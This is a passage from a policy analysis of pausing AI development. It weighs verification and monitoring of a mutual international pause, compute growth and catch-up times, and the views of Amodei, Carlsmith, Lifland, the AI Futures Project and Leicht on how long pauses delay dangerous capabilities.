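If both countries pause, neither falls behind the other, but each may suspect the other of continuing in secret. The table shows how quickly the follower's catch-up time shrinks in Gan's scenario, and how much more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating.

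| Time since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 months | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 10.3 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.4 times |
| 18 months | 7.1 months | 1.7 times |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 2.1 times |

Suppose the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later. With the same delay, they would have caught cheating that began at the start of the pause in time, but here they are more than a month too late.

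In Gan's main example, monitoring stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its research after an alarm. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up within 4.4 months even at the outset, and the agreement is never worth its monitoring cost. Even when the agreement holds, Gan requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable but would let most attempts succeed.

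The time shrinks because compute grows, so freezing chip stocks would stop it from shrinking. Governments that can't agree on a freeze can still slow the shrinking by protecting their algorithms or restricting a rival's chips. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader gives the leader 2.9 more months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader 1.3 more months.

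A mutual pause is useful mainly because it can last longer. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%, hardly better than the 29% when only the leader pauses. A 24-month mutual pause lowers it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff can also end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month mutual pause.

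Carlsmith thinks rivals may be more willing to cooperate than people assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead alone, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to hold back has a strong reason to hold back too, even without a threat of punishment. This works only if both governments believe the danger is large.

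### Where the main participants stand

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe AI is possible. None of these reasons concerns whether faster progress would later make up for a pause. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of that time to prevent dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

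He hopes for "an extra year or two" but doesn't estimate how much of the delay faster progress would later make up, which affects how long a pause must last. If research input doubles yearly and AI would otherwise reach critical capabilities in 12 months, a temporary pause would have to last 19 months to delay them by one year and 34 months to delay them by two. A limit that stays in force until AI reaches those capabilities is more promising, because developers can't use their full resources to catch up before then.

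His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a limit of this kind. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of its effect. If the waiting period started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because the rule would still be in force between the two milestones.

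Anthropic's own measures show that the lead a company loses by pausing can be very different from the resulting delay in AI progress. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, about 94% of the delay is recovered if the full six weeks count as the initial delay. Other research continued during the delay, so AI was probably never six weeks behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if it stayed in place throughout takeoff.

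Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

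The AI Futures Project now wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The next step would be to negotiate a long international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In August, the project's members still disagreed about whether aggressive limits should start immediately. The project uses its own model to estimate the delay from each measure, rather than assuming that faster progress later makes up the same share of every slowdown.

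A large recovery would hurt this plan less than it would hurt a plan for a pause alone, because the first pause here is mainly a way to get a deal. The plan's success depends more on whether China agrees and whether the deal can last for years while chips accumulate.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports developing ways to slow AI down and using them if the danger requires it. He thinks controls on compute could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years for safety research. He mentions that an overhang could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress, but doesn't estimate how much of the lost progress would be made up later.

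Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes pausing and then resuming. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he thinks the present situation is unusually favourable because there is little compute overhang, several developers are competing, and democracies control the chip supply chain. He expects any pause that politicians adopt to cover only one country and to leave out important safeguards. In a reply to that critique, Leicht added that the companies and investors behind today's AI might not survive a pause, and that others would then look for different routes to powerful AI, perhaps ones that need fewer chips and are harder to control.

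Leicht doesn't estimate how much of the delay from a pause would be made up later by faster progress, but his reply implies that the share would be small for today's approach to AI, because investment would collapse instead of building up. A pause would then delay AI for longer than most critics expect, and he objects to what might follow it. The critique's response is that a pause is meant to improve the situation in the meantime, and that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration once AI research no longer needs people.

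Leicht's fear of a collapse is most plausible for a long or open-ended pause. Investors could wait out a short pause with a known end, but they would keep paying for chips during it, so developers would make up more of the delay afterward. If he is right that there is little overhang today, the case for hurrying is also weaker, because developers have few unused chips.
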